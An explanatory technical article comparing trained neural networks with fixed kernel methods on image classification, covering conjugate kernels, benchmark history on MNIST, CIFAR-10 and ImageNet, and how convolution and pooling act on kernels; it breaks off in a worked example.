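# Why neural networks outperform fixed kernels on vision tasks: training the representation or building in prior knowledge

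## The question and the two explanations

Image classification means assigning a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Since 2012 the most accurate image classifiers have been neural networks, which pass a picture through layers of simple numerical units. The connections between units have strengths, called weights, which are adjusted using labelled examples. Kernel methods, a leading alternative in the years before, score how similar a new picture is to each labelled example and combine the labels according to the scores. Both families can fit very complicated functions, but trained networks classify photographs far more accurately than kernel methods that apply a standard similarity score to the pixels.

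One explanation is that training adjusts all of a network's layers to the task, so its *representation* (the values it computes just before its final linear classifier) suits the task better than a fixed description of the picture could. The other is that an image network's *architecture* (how it is wired) already encodes prior knowledge about pictures, for instance that neighbouring pixels are related, and that a kernel built on the same knowledge would do nearly as well.

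Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. The competition version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, dates the modern successes of neural networks from 2012, when AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the ImageNet competition by more than ten percentage points.

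### Kernels and feature maps

A *kernel* is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are and equals an inner product of their features:

k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′)

Here x is the input (for an image, the list of its pixel values), and the *feature map* φ turns x into another, usually much longer, list of numbers. A linear method applied to φ(x) can then fit a nonlinear function of x. For example, a cubic function of one variable x is a linear function of the four features 1, x, x² and x³.

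Three kernels serve as the standard ones:

- linear: k(x, x′) = x · x′
- polynomial: k(x, x′) = (1 + x · x′)ⁿ
- RBF, or Gaussian: k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2σ²)

The linear kernel's features are the pixels. The polynomial kernel's features are all products of up to n pixels, and Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, counts about 100 million of them for 100 pixels and n = 5. Computing the kernel still takes only one inner product of 100 numbers. The RBF kernel has infinitely many features, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. A similarity score qualifies as a kernel only if, for any set of inputs, the table of scores between them is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Positive semidefinite means that the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative, whatever the weights cᵢ.

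How does a kernel turn into a classifier? Take a linear function of the features, f(x) = θ · φ(x), and fit θ by gradient descent on the squared error, starting from θ = 0. Each step adds some multiple of the training images' feature vectors to θ. So θ always has the form Σ βᵢφ(xᵢ), and f(x) = Σ βᵢk(xᵢ, x), which involves the kernel and never the features themselves. In Hanada's derivation each step changes βᵢ in proportion to the error that remains on training image i. The process comes to rest when no error remains, that is, when Kβ = y, where K is the table of scores between all pairs of training images and y is the list of their labels. Solving for β gives the kernel regression predictor:

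f(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y

X is the set of training images, and k(x, X) is the row of similarity scores between the new image x and each training image. The method takes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that make the function reproduce the training labels exactly. With several classes, there is one such function per class, and the class with the largest output is the prediction. Practitioners usually add a small constant to the diagonal of K so that the function does not fit every mislabelled example.

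The labels enter this formula only through y. A kernel is fixed in the sense that its feature map stays the same whatever the task is.

Standard kernels also contain no information about image structure. Shuffling the pixels of every image in a dataset by the same random rule makes the images look like noise to a person, but it does not change x · x′ or |x − x′|², because both are sums over pixels and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. K and every prediction therefore stay the same, so an RBF kernel classifies shuffled digits exactly as well as intact ones. People can add some image structure to a kernel method by applying the kernel to *pre-designed features*, such as histograms of edge directions, which they choose before training starts.

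### What a convolutional network assumes about pictures

A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function, most often ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Such a layer has no more built-in knowledge of images than an RBF kernel does, because shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the outputs unchanged if the first layer's weights are shuffled to match.

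Convolutional networks restrict this wiring. Each unit in the first layer takes in only a small patch of the picture, say 3 by 3 pixels, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels should be interpreted together. All the units in one map apply the same nine weights, called a *filter*, at different positions. This operation, *convolution*, builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. When the picture shifts by two pixels, the map of outputs also shifts by two pixels, except at the edges. This property is called translation equivariance, written f(T(x)) = T(f(x)) for a convolution f, a picture x and a shift T.

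*Pooling* then sums or averages the outputs at nearby positions, or keeps the largest. A sum over all positions no longer depends on where the pattern was, so pooling builds in the assumption that exact position does not matter for the label. Filters in the second layer work on the maps from the first, so units in higher layers cover larger regions and respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Depth therefore builds in the assumption that large things consist of smaller things in some arrangement. Petrini's example is a dog, which has a head and limbs, and whose head has eyes, a nose and a mouth.

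These restrictions greatly reduce the number of weights. A 3 by 3 filter fits on an MNIST digit in 26 × 26 = 676 positions. A fully connected layer with 676 units would need 529,984 weights to connect to all 784 pixels. Limiting each unit to a 3 by 3 patch reduces this to 6,084, and sharing the same weights across positions reduces it to 9. Real layers use dozens or hundreds of filters, or *channels*, but the reduction is still large.

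The ideas behind this wiring came from neuroscience. Anselmi, Rosasco and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Networks are Hierarchical Kernel Machines*, trace it to Hubel and Wiesel's account of how cells in the visual cortex build on one another, and then to Fukushima's models of that account. (Many authors call a convolution filter a "kernel" too, *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) among them. The two meanings have nothing to do with each other.)

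None of the properties above depends on the values of the weights. A convolutional network has local filters, translation equivariance and pooling whether its weights are random or trained.

### The case for architecture and the case for training

*Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2017; first circulated in 2016) ends by discussing the roles of training and architecture separately. It leaves the question of training mostly to future research, but clearly leans towards the view that optimising the representation layers contributes relatively little, and cites studies in support.

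They offer several pieces of evidence. Networks train well only from suitable random starting weights. Several groups had reached competitive accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other small datasets by training only the last layer, and architectures that did well this way also tended to do well after full training. A group led by Giryes had found that training barely changes the histogram of distances between image representations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and changes it only moderately on ImageNet.

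Some of this evidence is weak. Good starting weights may be necessary because training has to change the representation a great deal, so the need for them does not show that later training adds little. The distance histogram is also weak evidence because it records how many pairs of images lie at each distance, not which pairs. Training could bring the cats together and push the dogs away while leaving the histogram nearly unchanged. The studies of last-layer training address the question directly, but they are limited by the size of their datasets and by their age, since "competitive" referred to the standards of the early 2010s.

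The argument about architecture is more original. Researchers already knew that two-layer fully connected networks can express any function an image classifier might need, yet do worse than convolutional networks on images. So what a network can express does not explain the difference. Daniely and colleagues instead study what a network can learn from a reasonable number of examples, by assigning a fixed kernel to each architecture.

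Every kernel assigns each function a *norm*, and the number of examples sufficient to learn a function grows with the square of its norm. The paper compares two kernels on strings of n values, each +1 or −1, and considers functions whose norm is at most slightly more than n. Under the fully connected kernel, products of one or two values in the string fall within this limit, but products of three or more do not, whatever nonlinear function the units use. The second kernel comes from a network with a convolutional layer, whose windows are slightly shorter than log n. Under this kernel, the same limit includes *any* yes-or-no function of the values in a window, provided that flipping all the signs leaves it unchanged. It also includes sums of n such functions. The convolutional structure thus gives complicated local functions a smaller norm, even though only the last layer is trained.

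The example uses strings, but the argument also applies in two dimensions. It proves that a kernel can benefit from local connectivity when the function to be learned consists of local pieces. Whether the function from photographs to labels has this structure is an empirical question.

The more common view emphasizes training. Barzilai (2026) opens *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* by noting that people largely attribute the success of neural networks to the useful representations the networks learn from data, and *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes feature learning as "widely credited for the empirical success of deep networks". These statements report a consensus rather than measure how much accuracy the learned representation adds on images.

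The consensus does have an argument behind it, and Hanada gives one version. Kernel methods work if people are clever enough to design a good kernel for each problem, but "it is safer to assume that we are not smart". The right features depend on the shape of the boundary between the classes, which nobody knows in advance. A network learns its features from the data. On this account, the last hidden layer of a trained network is itself a feature map, and training has in effect chosen the kernel.

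Mairal (2016), in *End-to-End Kernel Learning with Supervised Convolutional Kernel Networks*, took the same side from within the kernel community. Mairal called a representation adapted to the task the "cornerstone of deep neural networks" and one of the main reasons for their success, and observed that kernel methods seem by nature incompatible with it. Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Kernel Networks*, had earlier reported nearly state-of-the-art results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with kernels of a convolutional design. Daniely and colleagues cite that paper as one of two showing that training only the last layer gives competitive accuracy, which supports the claim that training the representation matters little. Mairal nevertheless went on to build a method for training it.

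### Two meanings of fine-tuning

People often state the training explanation by saying that networks "fine-tune" their representation. Fine-tuning now means continuing to train a *pretrained* network, one that has already learned from a large dataset, on a new and usually smaller task. For example, someone might take a network trained on English letters, replace its last layer, and continue training it on German ones. Comparing networks with kernels requires a broader sense, in which fine-tuning the representation means adjusting all layers by gradient descent on the task, whether the starting weights are pretrained or random.

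The two senses of fine-tuning call for different controls. If a network starts from random weights and gets no fine-tuning in the broad sense, its representation reflects only its architecture. A pretrained network that gets no fine-tuning in the narrow sense still has a representation learned from other data.

A result from November 2026 shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained pretrained vision models further to better predict recordings of brain activity. Two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-S and ResNet-50, improved little or got worse. Vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and combine information from all of them with far less built-in knowledge of images, improved more with the extra training. This does not show that convolutional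 networks benefit little from a trained representation, because theirs had already been trained on images before the experiment began, and the task was not classification.

### What each explanation predicts

To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, we can keep a network's architecture but leave its representation untrained, which makes it a kernel method. Let the network be f(x) = v · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation and v holds the weights of the last layer. If all the earlier weights are set at random and never trained, φ is a fixed feature map, training v is a linear problem with no bad local minima, and the kernel is φ(x) · φ(x′). As the number of channels grows, this random kernel converges to a deterministic one, the *conjugate kernel*, which depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

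If architecture explains the gap, the conjugate kernel of a convolutional network should be nearly as accurate as the trained network and much more accurate than the RBF kernel. Networks without knowledge of images built into their architecture should do poorly even when every layer is trained. If training explains the gap, the architecture-derived kernel should be far less accurate than the trained network and close to the standard kernels, while a fully connected network should improve a lot when its representation is trained. Both predictions need to specify the amount of training data, because prior knowledge can substitute for examples and its advantage may shrink as the number of examples grows.

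Daniely (2017) proved in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* that ordinary gradient training of all layers does at least about as well as the best function of moderate norm in the conjugate kernel's function class, provided that the network is large enough, the learning rate small enough and the training long enough. This is a lower bound on the trained network's performance, and it does not show how much better the network can do.

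In an early comparison on CIFAR-10, Daniely, Frostig and colleagues (2017) trained nine small networks with two convolutional layers each and one fully connected network, then fitted the matching kernels, approximating each with a million random features (*Random Features for Compositional Kernels*). The convolutional entries below are for the design that performed best of the nine both as a kernel and as a network.

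| Architecture | Fixed kernel | Network, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 60.01% | 55.09% |
| Convolutional | 72.88% | 77.09% |

The trained convolutional network is 17 points more accurate than the fully connected kernel, which treats the picture as one long vector. Switching to the convolutional kernel closes almost 13 of those points without any training of the representation, and training adds the other 4. This seems to favor architecture, and Daniely described the kernel's performance as close to the network's. The remaining gap might look larger in terms of errors, since the trained network makes about 15% fewer mistakes than the convolutional kernel. These networks were also very small. The best ones on CIFAR-10 at the time were well above 90%, and we cannot tell from a comparison at 77% whether the convolutional kernel would keep up with those.

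Making the two changes in the opposite order gives a different answer. Training the fully connected network first loses 5 points, and then switching to convolution gains 22. The loss does not contradict the theorem, because ordinary networks need not meet its conditions on size and learning rate. So convolution adds 13 points with a fixed representation and 22 with a trained one, while training the representation helps the convolutional network and hurts the fully connected one.

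Petrini asks whether the success of neural networks comes from their adaptability, their architecture or some combination, and reviews studies that compare two ways of training the same network. In the *lazy regime* the weights barely move and the network behaves like a fixed kernel, while under *feature learning* the representation changes substantially. On image tasks, fully connected networks tend to do better in the lazy regime, and convolutional networks generally do better with feature learning. Petrini's explanation is that a network with an unsuitable architecture can overfit when it learns features, because it learns the wrong ones. If that is right, part of the gap between networks and fixed kernels comes from architecture and feature learning acting together, and the share credited to each will depend on which architecture one starts from.

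## Benchmark results for standard kernels and trained networks

The gap between kernels and trained networks depends on the type of image. On handwritten digits, kernel methods nearly matched the best convolutional networks of 1998 and had slightly outperformed them by 2002. On photographs, kernel methods fell far behind networks in 2012, even with carefully designed features.

### Handwritten digits, 1998 to 2002

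Most kernel methods in the digit comparisons were *support vector machines* (SVMs). An SVM predicts with a weighted sum of similarity scores, Σ βᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b, much as kernel regression does, but it chooses the weights differently. For two classes with labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, it finds the shortest vector θ that satisfies

yᵢ(θ · φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1

for every training example i. The shortest θ leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes in feature space. Only examples at the edge of this gap get a nonzero weight βᵢ, and these examples are the *support vectors*. Removing all the others and training again would give the same classifier. To recognise ten digits, people train ten such machines, each separating one digit from the other nine, and pick the digit whose machine gives the largest output.

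In 1998 Yann LeCun and three co-authors compared SVMs with several kinds of network on MNIST, including the convolutional networks LeNet-4 and LeNet-5. They used 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists those results alongside others.

| Classifier | Change to the training digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | none | 12.0% |
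| Fully connected network, 1,000 hidden units | none | 4.5% |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | none | 1.4% |
| SVM, polynomial kernel of degree 4 | slanted digits straightened | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | none | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5 | distorted copies added | 0.8% |
| SVM, polynomial kernel of degree 9 | shifted copies added | 0.8% |
| LeNet-4, three networks combined | distorted copies added | 0.7% |

A difference of 0.1 percentage points is ten test digits, and chance alone can move an error rate by about that much on a test of this size, so the last three rows are close to a tie. On unmodified digits, LeNet-5 made about 45 fewer mistakes than the Gaussian-kernel SVM, a small but real lead.

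In 1998 the fully connected network did much worse than the SVM, although training had adjusted all its layers and the SVM's feature map was fixed. Neither has any built-in knowledge of images. Much of the gap came from how people trained such networks, so it is not strong evidence against trained representations. By 2003 a fully connected network with 800 hidden units had an error of 1.6% on the unchanged digits. It used a different training loss, cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability.

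*Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines* (Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik, 1996) introduced the method behind the shifted copies in the table. It trains an SVM, applies transformations that leave the label unchanged, such as a one-pixel shift, to the support vectors, and then trains a second SVM on the support vectors and their copies. Copying only the support vectors reduces computation, since the other examples have no influence on the boundary. DeCoste and Schölkopf extended the method in 2002. One-pixel shifts reduced the error of a degree-9 polynomial kernel to 0.68%, and shifts of up to two pixels on straightened digits reduced it to 0.56%. That was better than any result from 1998, but in 2003 a convolutional network trained on elastically distorted digits reached 0.4%.

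These results are early evidence for the prior-knowledge explanation because the copies do not change the feature map φ. They only add the information that a digit moved by a pixel is still the same digit, which convolution and pooling build into a network's wiring. Suppose that all the shifted copies T(xᵢ) of a digit carried the same weight. Then the prediction would be

f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ Σ_T k(T(xᵢ), x)

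The inner sum is itself a similarity score between x and digit i, and it changes little when x moves by a pixel. Adding copies is thus roughly the same as switching to a kernel that tolerates small shifts. (A real SVM gives the copies different weights, so the match is not exact.)

People can also write such knowledge directly into the kernel. Schölkopf, Simard and colleagues (1998), in *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels*, did this with a training set of only 5,000 digits of 20 by 20 pixels. A linear SVM had an error of 9.8% and a degree-4 polynomial kernel 4.0%. The polynomial kernel's features are all products of four pixels, including pixels at opposite corners, and most of these products tell us little about a digit. Their alternative favours products of nearby pixels. To compare two images x and x′, it

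1. multiplies them pixel by pixel,
2. adds up the products within small overlapping windows, giving more weight to the centre of each window,
3. squares the total for each window,
4. sums over all windows and squares the result.

The resulting kernel is still degree 4 but is dominated by local patterns, and its error was 3.1%. Adding shifted copies to the ordinary polynomial kernel gave 2.8%. Combining the two gave 2.0%, half the error of the original kernel. Blurring the digits beforehand did not help at any of the ten widths tested, so the improvement does not come from smoothing.

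It makes sense that the two changes add up. The local kernel compares a window in x with the window at the same place in x′, so it captures the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together but doesn't protect against shifts. The copies provide that protection. Together they cover two of the assumptions that a convolutional network makes, without training a representation. The same changes reduced the error from 4.2% to 3.0% on a second set of digits, from the US Postal Service.

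Chapelle and Schölkopf (2001), in *Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines*, stated that choosing a kernel amounts to choosing a representation of the data, so the kernel should include any prior knowledge of the problem.

Results on MNIST may not carry over to photographs. The digits are centred, equal in size and have almost no background. Most of the relevant prior knowledge fits in a line or two: small shifts, slants and distortions do not change the digit. Even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no training stage and copies the label of the most similar training digits, reached 0.52% error in 2007 with a similarity measure that allows for these changes. Nobody has a comparable list of the changes that can be made to a photograph of a dog without changing its label.

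### How image classifiers worked before 2012

Kernel methods also need a lot of memory and computation on large datasets. The table K of similarity scores has 3.6 billion entries for MNIST's 60,000 training digits and about 1.4 trillion for ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. Researchers usually avoided computing K by fitting a linear classifier to a long list of pre-designed features for each picture. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) describes a leading system of this type.

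The method first cuts the image into overlapping patches of 24 by 24 pixels, one every four pixels, at five scales, which gives about 10,000 patches. A descriptor called SIFT then turns each patch into 128 numbers, which record how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each of 16 cells of the patch. Principal component analysis, a standard compression technique, reduces the 128 numbers to 64.

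The next step summarises the patches of one picture. Beforehand, the researchers fit a mixture of 256 Gaussian distributions to around a million patch descriptors from many pictures. Each Gaussian k stands for one type of patch, with a typical descriptor μₖ, a spread σₖ and a share wₖ of all patches. For a new picture with patch descriptors x₁, …, x_T, the system computes two lists of 64 numbers for each type:

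(1 / T√wₖ) Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ) / σₖ

(1 / T√(2wₖ)) Σₜ γₜ(k) [(xₜ − μₖ)² / σₖ² − 1]

Here γₜ(k) is the probability that patch t belongs to type k. The first list records how this picture's patches of type k differ on average from the typical patch of that type, and the second records whether they vary more or less than usual. The lists for all types together form the *Fisher vector*, which has 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 entries. Computing it for the whole picture and for the top, middle and bottom stripes gives 131,072 entries in total.

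The system then replaces each entry with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the sign, and scales the vector to length one. A linear SVM for each class takes this vector as its input.

The labels affect only this last step. People designed SIFT by hand, and the compression and the 256 patch types come from unlabelled patches. The inner product of two Fisher vectors is therefore a fixed kernel.

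However, the system does build in knowledge of images. It works on local patches, treats a patch the same way wherever it appears, and sums over positions. In these respects it resembles a shallow convolutional network with hand-made filters. It lacks the many layers of a deep network, and its features are not trained on the labels.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

The annual ImageNet contest scored entries by *top-5 error*, the share of test photographs for which the correct class is not among five guesses. The results that ImageNet (2012) published for the classification task include these:

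| Team | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision | Convolutional network, extra training data | 15.3% |
| SuperVision | Convolutional network, supplied data only | 16.4% |
| ISI | Fisher vectors from several descriptors | 26.2% |
| Oxford VGG | Fisher vectors, combined with object detectors | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | Fisher vectors, about a million entries per picture | 27.1% |

The SuperVision team consisted of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Their network, now known as AlexNet, took raw pixel values and had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million weights. It trained for about a week on two graphics processors. To limit overfitting, they used *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

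With the same training data as its rivals, the network made about 37% fewer errors than the best Fisher-vector entry. In the 2010 contest, which used different test pictures, a system built on SIFT and a second hand-designed descriptor had an error of 28.8%, according to ImageNet. Two more years of work on hand-designed features had therefore reduced the error by roughly two or three percentage points, while the network reduced it by a further ten in one step. The organisers also found that SuperVision did better than ISI on nearly all of ImageNet's categories.

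### Accuracy levels since then

*Learning structured data with random features and kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz, 2021) includes a table in which the best convolutional networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so later networks can have improved on them by less than one percentage point.

Kernels that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, such as the RBF kernel, score far lower. The fully connected kernel in the previous section's comparison, for example, reached 60%. Such figures change slowly, because a fixed kernel on a fixed dataset can improve only through better preprocessing or settings for a few constants, such as the RBF kernel's width σ. The gap between these kernels and trained networks is about 40 points on small photographs, compared with half a point on digits. Kernels derived from convolutional architectures close much of this gap, reaching 90% in Misiakiewicz's table.

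Ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure robustness to small changes in the input, and fixed kernels can be more robust than trained networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares Gaussian and Laplacian kernels on pixels with fully connected and convolutional networks, using both ordinary pictures and pictures altered by tiny amounts chosen to cause mistakes. (The Laplacian kernel resembles the Gaussian but uses the distance between two pictures, not its square.) On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the kernels were nearly as accurate as the networks on unaltered pictures and much more accurate on altered ones. On tasks with more than two classes, the kernels' advantage on altered inputs reached 40 points in some cases. Networks trained on altered pictures did about as well as the kernels on some datasets.

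In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) build deep networks in which each layer uses an RBF kernel to compare its input with stored inputs from training. They report promising results on image classification, but these are not fixed-kernel results. In the upper layers the kernel compares the outputs of trained layers, so the representation changes during training, as in any other deep network.

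### Why these comparisons do not identify the cause

The 2012 contest results show a large gap but not its cause, because the winning entry differed from the others in many ways at once, and several of these differences can change error rates substantially on their own.

XRCE/INRIA submitted two Fisher-vector systems. One described each image with 64,000 numbers and had an error of 33.4%, while the other used about a million and had an error of 27.1%. Most of that six-point difference probably comes from the larger image descriptions, although the second system also processed SIFT and colour features separately before combining them. SuperVision had far more computing power than earlier networks, and it is hard to know how well a Fisher-vector system would have done with a comparable amount.

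Extra data mattered less in that contest, since it accounts for only 1.1 points of SuperVision's result. Training on altered copies of the pictures, known as *data augmentation*, can matter a great deal. On MNIST, elastic distortions cut the error of the fully connected network with 800 hidden units from 1.6% to 0.7%. In 2010 a much larger fully connected network reached 0.35% with the same kind of distortions, and a large convolutional network reached the same error a year later. On digits, augmentation can therefore supply the knowledge that convolution would otherwise build in. Krizhevsky's team also trained on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the photographs, so part of their network's knowledge about images came from the data rather than its architecture.

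The effect of tuning is just as hard to separate out. Sánchez and colleagues measured what the square roots, the rescaling and the stripes contribute to the Fisher vector on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of about 10,000 photographs in 20 classes. Average precision was 49.6 out of 100 without them and 61.8 with them, though none of the three changes the basic idea of the method. Comparing networks with an unrefined Fisher-vector system would therefore have made the case for networks look much stronger than comparing them with a refined one did. Conversely, the fully connected networks of 1998 made that case look weaker than more refined ones would have.

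The digit experiments of Schölkopf and colleagues are more informative about causes than the ImageNet contest, because they changed one assumption at a time and kept the same learning method. The contest had no comparable pairs of entries to separate the effect of training the representation from that of building in prior knowledge. No team entered AlexNet's architecture with its filters left at their random starting values or trained the Fisher-vector pipeline end to end.

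## How an architecture defines a fixed kernel

We can derive an architecture's conjugate kernel by starting from a single very wide layer with random weights. Depth, local filters and pooling each add one operation to that layer's kernel.

### One wide layer with random weights

Suppose a layer has m units, and unit j outputs σ(wⱼ · x), where σ is the nonlinear function. The entries of each wⱼ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and nobody trains them. With a factor of 1/√m to keep its length stable, the representation is φ(x) = (σ(w₁ · x), …, σ(wₘ · x)) / √m, and its kernel is

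φ(x) · φ(x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ · x) σ(wⱼ · x′)

This is an average of m independent random numbers with the same distribution. As m grows, the average settles at their expected value:

k(x, x′) = E[σ(w · x) σ(w · x′)]

This limit is the layer's conjugate kernel, also called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. The outputs of a wide untrained network at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution over the random draw of the weights, and this kernel gives their covariances.

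The pair w · x and w · x′ is also jointly normal, with variances |x|² and |x′|² and covariance x · x′. The kernel therefore depends on x and x′ only through these three numbers. For inputs of length one, it depends only on r = x · x′. Daniely and colleagues call this function of r the *dual activation*, σ̂(r).

For ReLU, we can work it out with some plane geometry. Use σ(z) = √2 max(0, z), where the √2 makes σ̂(1) = 1, and let α = arccos r be the angle between x and x′. Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and x′ matters. Its direction is uniformly random and its squared length averages 2. A unit contributes only if this direction is within 90 degrees of both inputs, which leaves an arc of π − α. Measuring the direction a from x,

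σ̂ = (2/π) ∫ cos a cos(a − α) da, from a = α − π/2 to a = π/2

and the integral gives

σ̂(r) = (√(1 − r²) + (π − arccos r) r) / π

The kernel is 1 for identical inputs, 0.609 for inputs with r = 0.5, 0.318 for inputs at right angles (r = 0), and 0 for opposite inputs. It is above zero at right angles because a quarter of the random units are active for both inputs. For inputs of other lengths, the kernel is |x||x′| σ̂(r), since doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output.

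The formula's expansion in powers of r begins 1/π + r/2 + r²/2π. These three terms make up about 98% of its value at r = 1, so the kernel is close to a quadratic polynomial kernel. Other nonlinear functions give standard kernels exactly. On inputs of length one, a suitably scaled exponential unit gives e^(r − 1), which is an RBF kernel, and the unit (z² − 1)/√2 gives r². Changing the nonlinear function therefore only changes which function of x · x′ the kernel is, so any knowledge of image structure has to come from how the units are connected.

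### Computation skeletons

Daniely and colleagues describe arbitrary wiring with a diagram they call a *computation skeleton*. Its input nodes stand for the coordinates of the input, such as pixels. Every other node carries a nonlinear function, arrows show which nodes feed which, and one node is the output. A skeleton has no weights. It becomes a network when each internal node is replaced with m units, the units are connected wherever the skeleton has an arrow, and the weights are drawn at random. In a convolutional network, m is the number of channels.

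The skeleton also defines a kernel, one node at a time. At an input node i, the kernel is the product of the two inputs' values there, xᵢ · x′ᵢ. (Daniely and colleagues first turn each pixel value into a point on a circle, so that every coordinate has length one.) At any other node v,

κᵥ(x, x′) = σ̂ᵥ( average of κᵤ(x, x′) over all nodes u that feed v )

and the value at the output node is the kernel of the architecture.

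The wiring of a skeleton can make its kernel depend on where two inputs differ. For example, two strings of four values, each +1 or −1, might disagree in two places. In a skeleton with two fully connected ReLU layers, the average over the inputs is 0, the first layer gives 0.318 and the second gives 0.494, wherever the disagreements are. Suppose the first layer instead has three overlapping windows of width 2. If the strings disagree in places 1 and 3, every window contains one disagreement and the result is again 0.494. If they disagree in places 1 and 2, the windows give 0, 0.318 and 1, and the output node gives 0.569. This value is higher because one window contains no disagreement. A fully connected kernel gives the same value in both cases, whatever its depth.

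Adding depth without local structure eventually makes the kernel worse. Starting from r = 0, successive fully connected ReLU layers give 0.318, 0.494, 0.605, approaching 1, so a very deep kernel barely distinguishes any two inputs. Daniely and colleagues prove that, for any nonlinear σ, the kernel approaches a constant as depth grows, though the constant need not be 1.

Their main theorem connects the skeleton's kernel to networks of finite width. For a ReLU skeleton with s internal nodes and depth d, a random network approximates the kernel on a given pair of inputs to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

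m ≥ C d² log(s/δ) / ε²

where C is a constant and ε is at most about 1/d. Halving the error takes four times as many channels, while the number of nodes matters only through its logarithm, so a large picture is not much harder than a small one. For bounded smooth functions such as tanh, the proven width grows exponentially with depth. A companion theorem covers the functions themselves. Training only the last layer of a wide enough random network can do about as well as any function of moderate norm under the skeleton's kernel, and vice versa. The width in that theorem grows with 1/ε⁴, a rate that Daniely and colleagues themselves consider rather large.

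### Convolution and pooling as operations on pairs of positions

The theorem assumes that units at different positions have separate weights. Daniely and colleagues call the extension to shared filters straightforward, but sharing changes the kernel once a network also pools. The explanation uses the similarity between every position in one picture and every position in the other.

Let xₚ be the three colour values of a picture at position p, and start with the table k(p, q) = xₚ · x′_q. For two 32 by 32 photographs, the table has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, a little over a million. Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, write each network operation as an operation on this table:

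1. **Convolution.** A 3 by 3 filter takes in nine neighbouring positions as one long list. The inner product of two lists is the sum of the products of their entries, so the new k(p, q) is the sum of k(p + d, q + d) over the nine offsets d.
2. **ReLU.** Divide k(p, q) by the lengths of the two feature vectors, apply σ̂, and multiply by the lengths again.
3. **Average pooling.** The inner product of two averages is the average over all pairs. The new entry for regions P and Q is therefore the average of k(p, q) over every p in P and every q in Q, which for 2 by 2 pooling means 16 pairs.

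Five rounds of 2 by 2 pooling shrink the table for two 32 by 32 pictures to a single number, their similarity. In 2020, Shankar and colleagues saw no clear kernel counterpart for three common parts of networks: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output; max pooling, which keeps the largest value; and batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs using the statistics of a group of examples.

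Without pooling, the last layer has a separate weight for every position, so the final step sums only the entries with p = q. By the rules for convolution and ReLU, those entries depend only on earlier entries with p = q. Sharing filters across positions, which makes a convolutional network translation equivariant, therefore does not change the kernel. Sharing has a large effect once a pooling layer brings in the pairs with p ≠ q, because with separate random filters at p and q, the entry for that pair would reflect only the average output of random units and not how similar the two patches are.

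### A worked example

The signal x = (1, 0, 0, 0) has one bright pixel, x′ = (0, 0, 1, 0) is x shifted by two places, and z = (1, 1, 0, 0) is x with an extra bright pixel. A useful image kernel should score x and x′ as very similar, because they show the same pattern in different places.

We use r² as the dual activation because it lets us compute the kernels by hand, and we normalise each kernel so that its value for any signal with itself is 1. The plain kernel is (x · x′)² / (|x|²|x′|²). It gives 0 for x and x′, which have no bright pixel in common, and 1/2 for x and z.

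Next, cut each signal into patches of width 2, wrapping around at the end:

- x gives (1,0), (0,0), (0,0), (0,1)
- x′ gives (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,0)
- z gives (1,1), (1,0), (0,0), (0,1)

The pooled patch kernel takes the inner product of every patch of one signal with every patch of the other, squares each one, and adds up the 16 results. For x and x′ the sum is 2, from the two matching pairs. The sum is also 2 for x with itself and for x′ with itself, so the normalized similarity of x and x′ is 2/√(2 × 2) = 1. For x and z the sum is 4, and for z with itself it is 10, so their normalized similarity is 4/√(2 × 10) = 0.894. The order has reversed, and x is now more similar to its shift than to z.

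Two further variants separate the contributions of patches and pooling.

| Kernel | x and its shift x′ | x and z |
|---|---|---|
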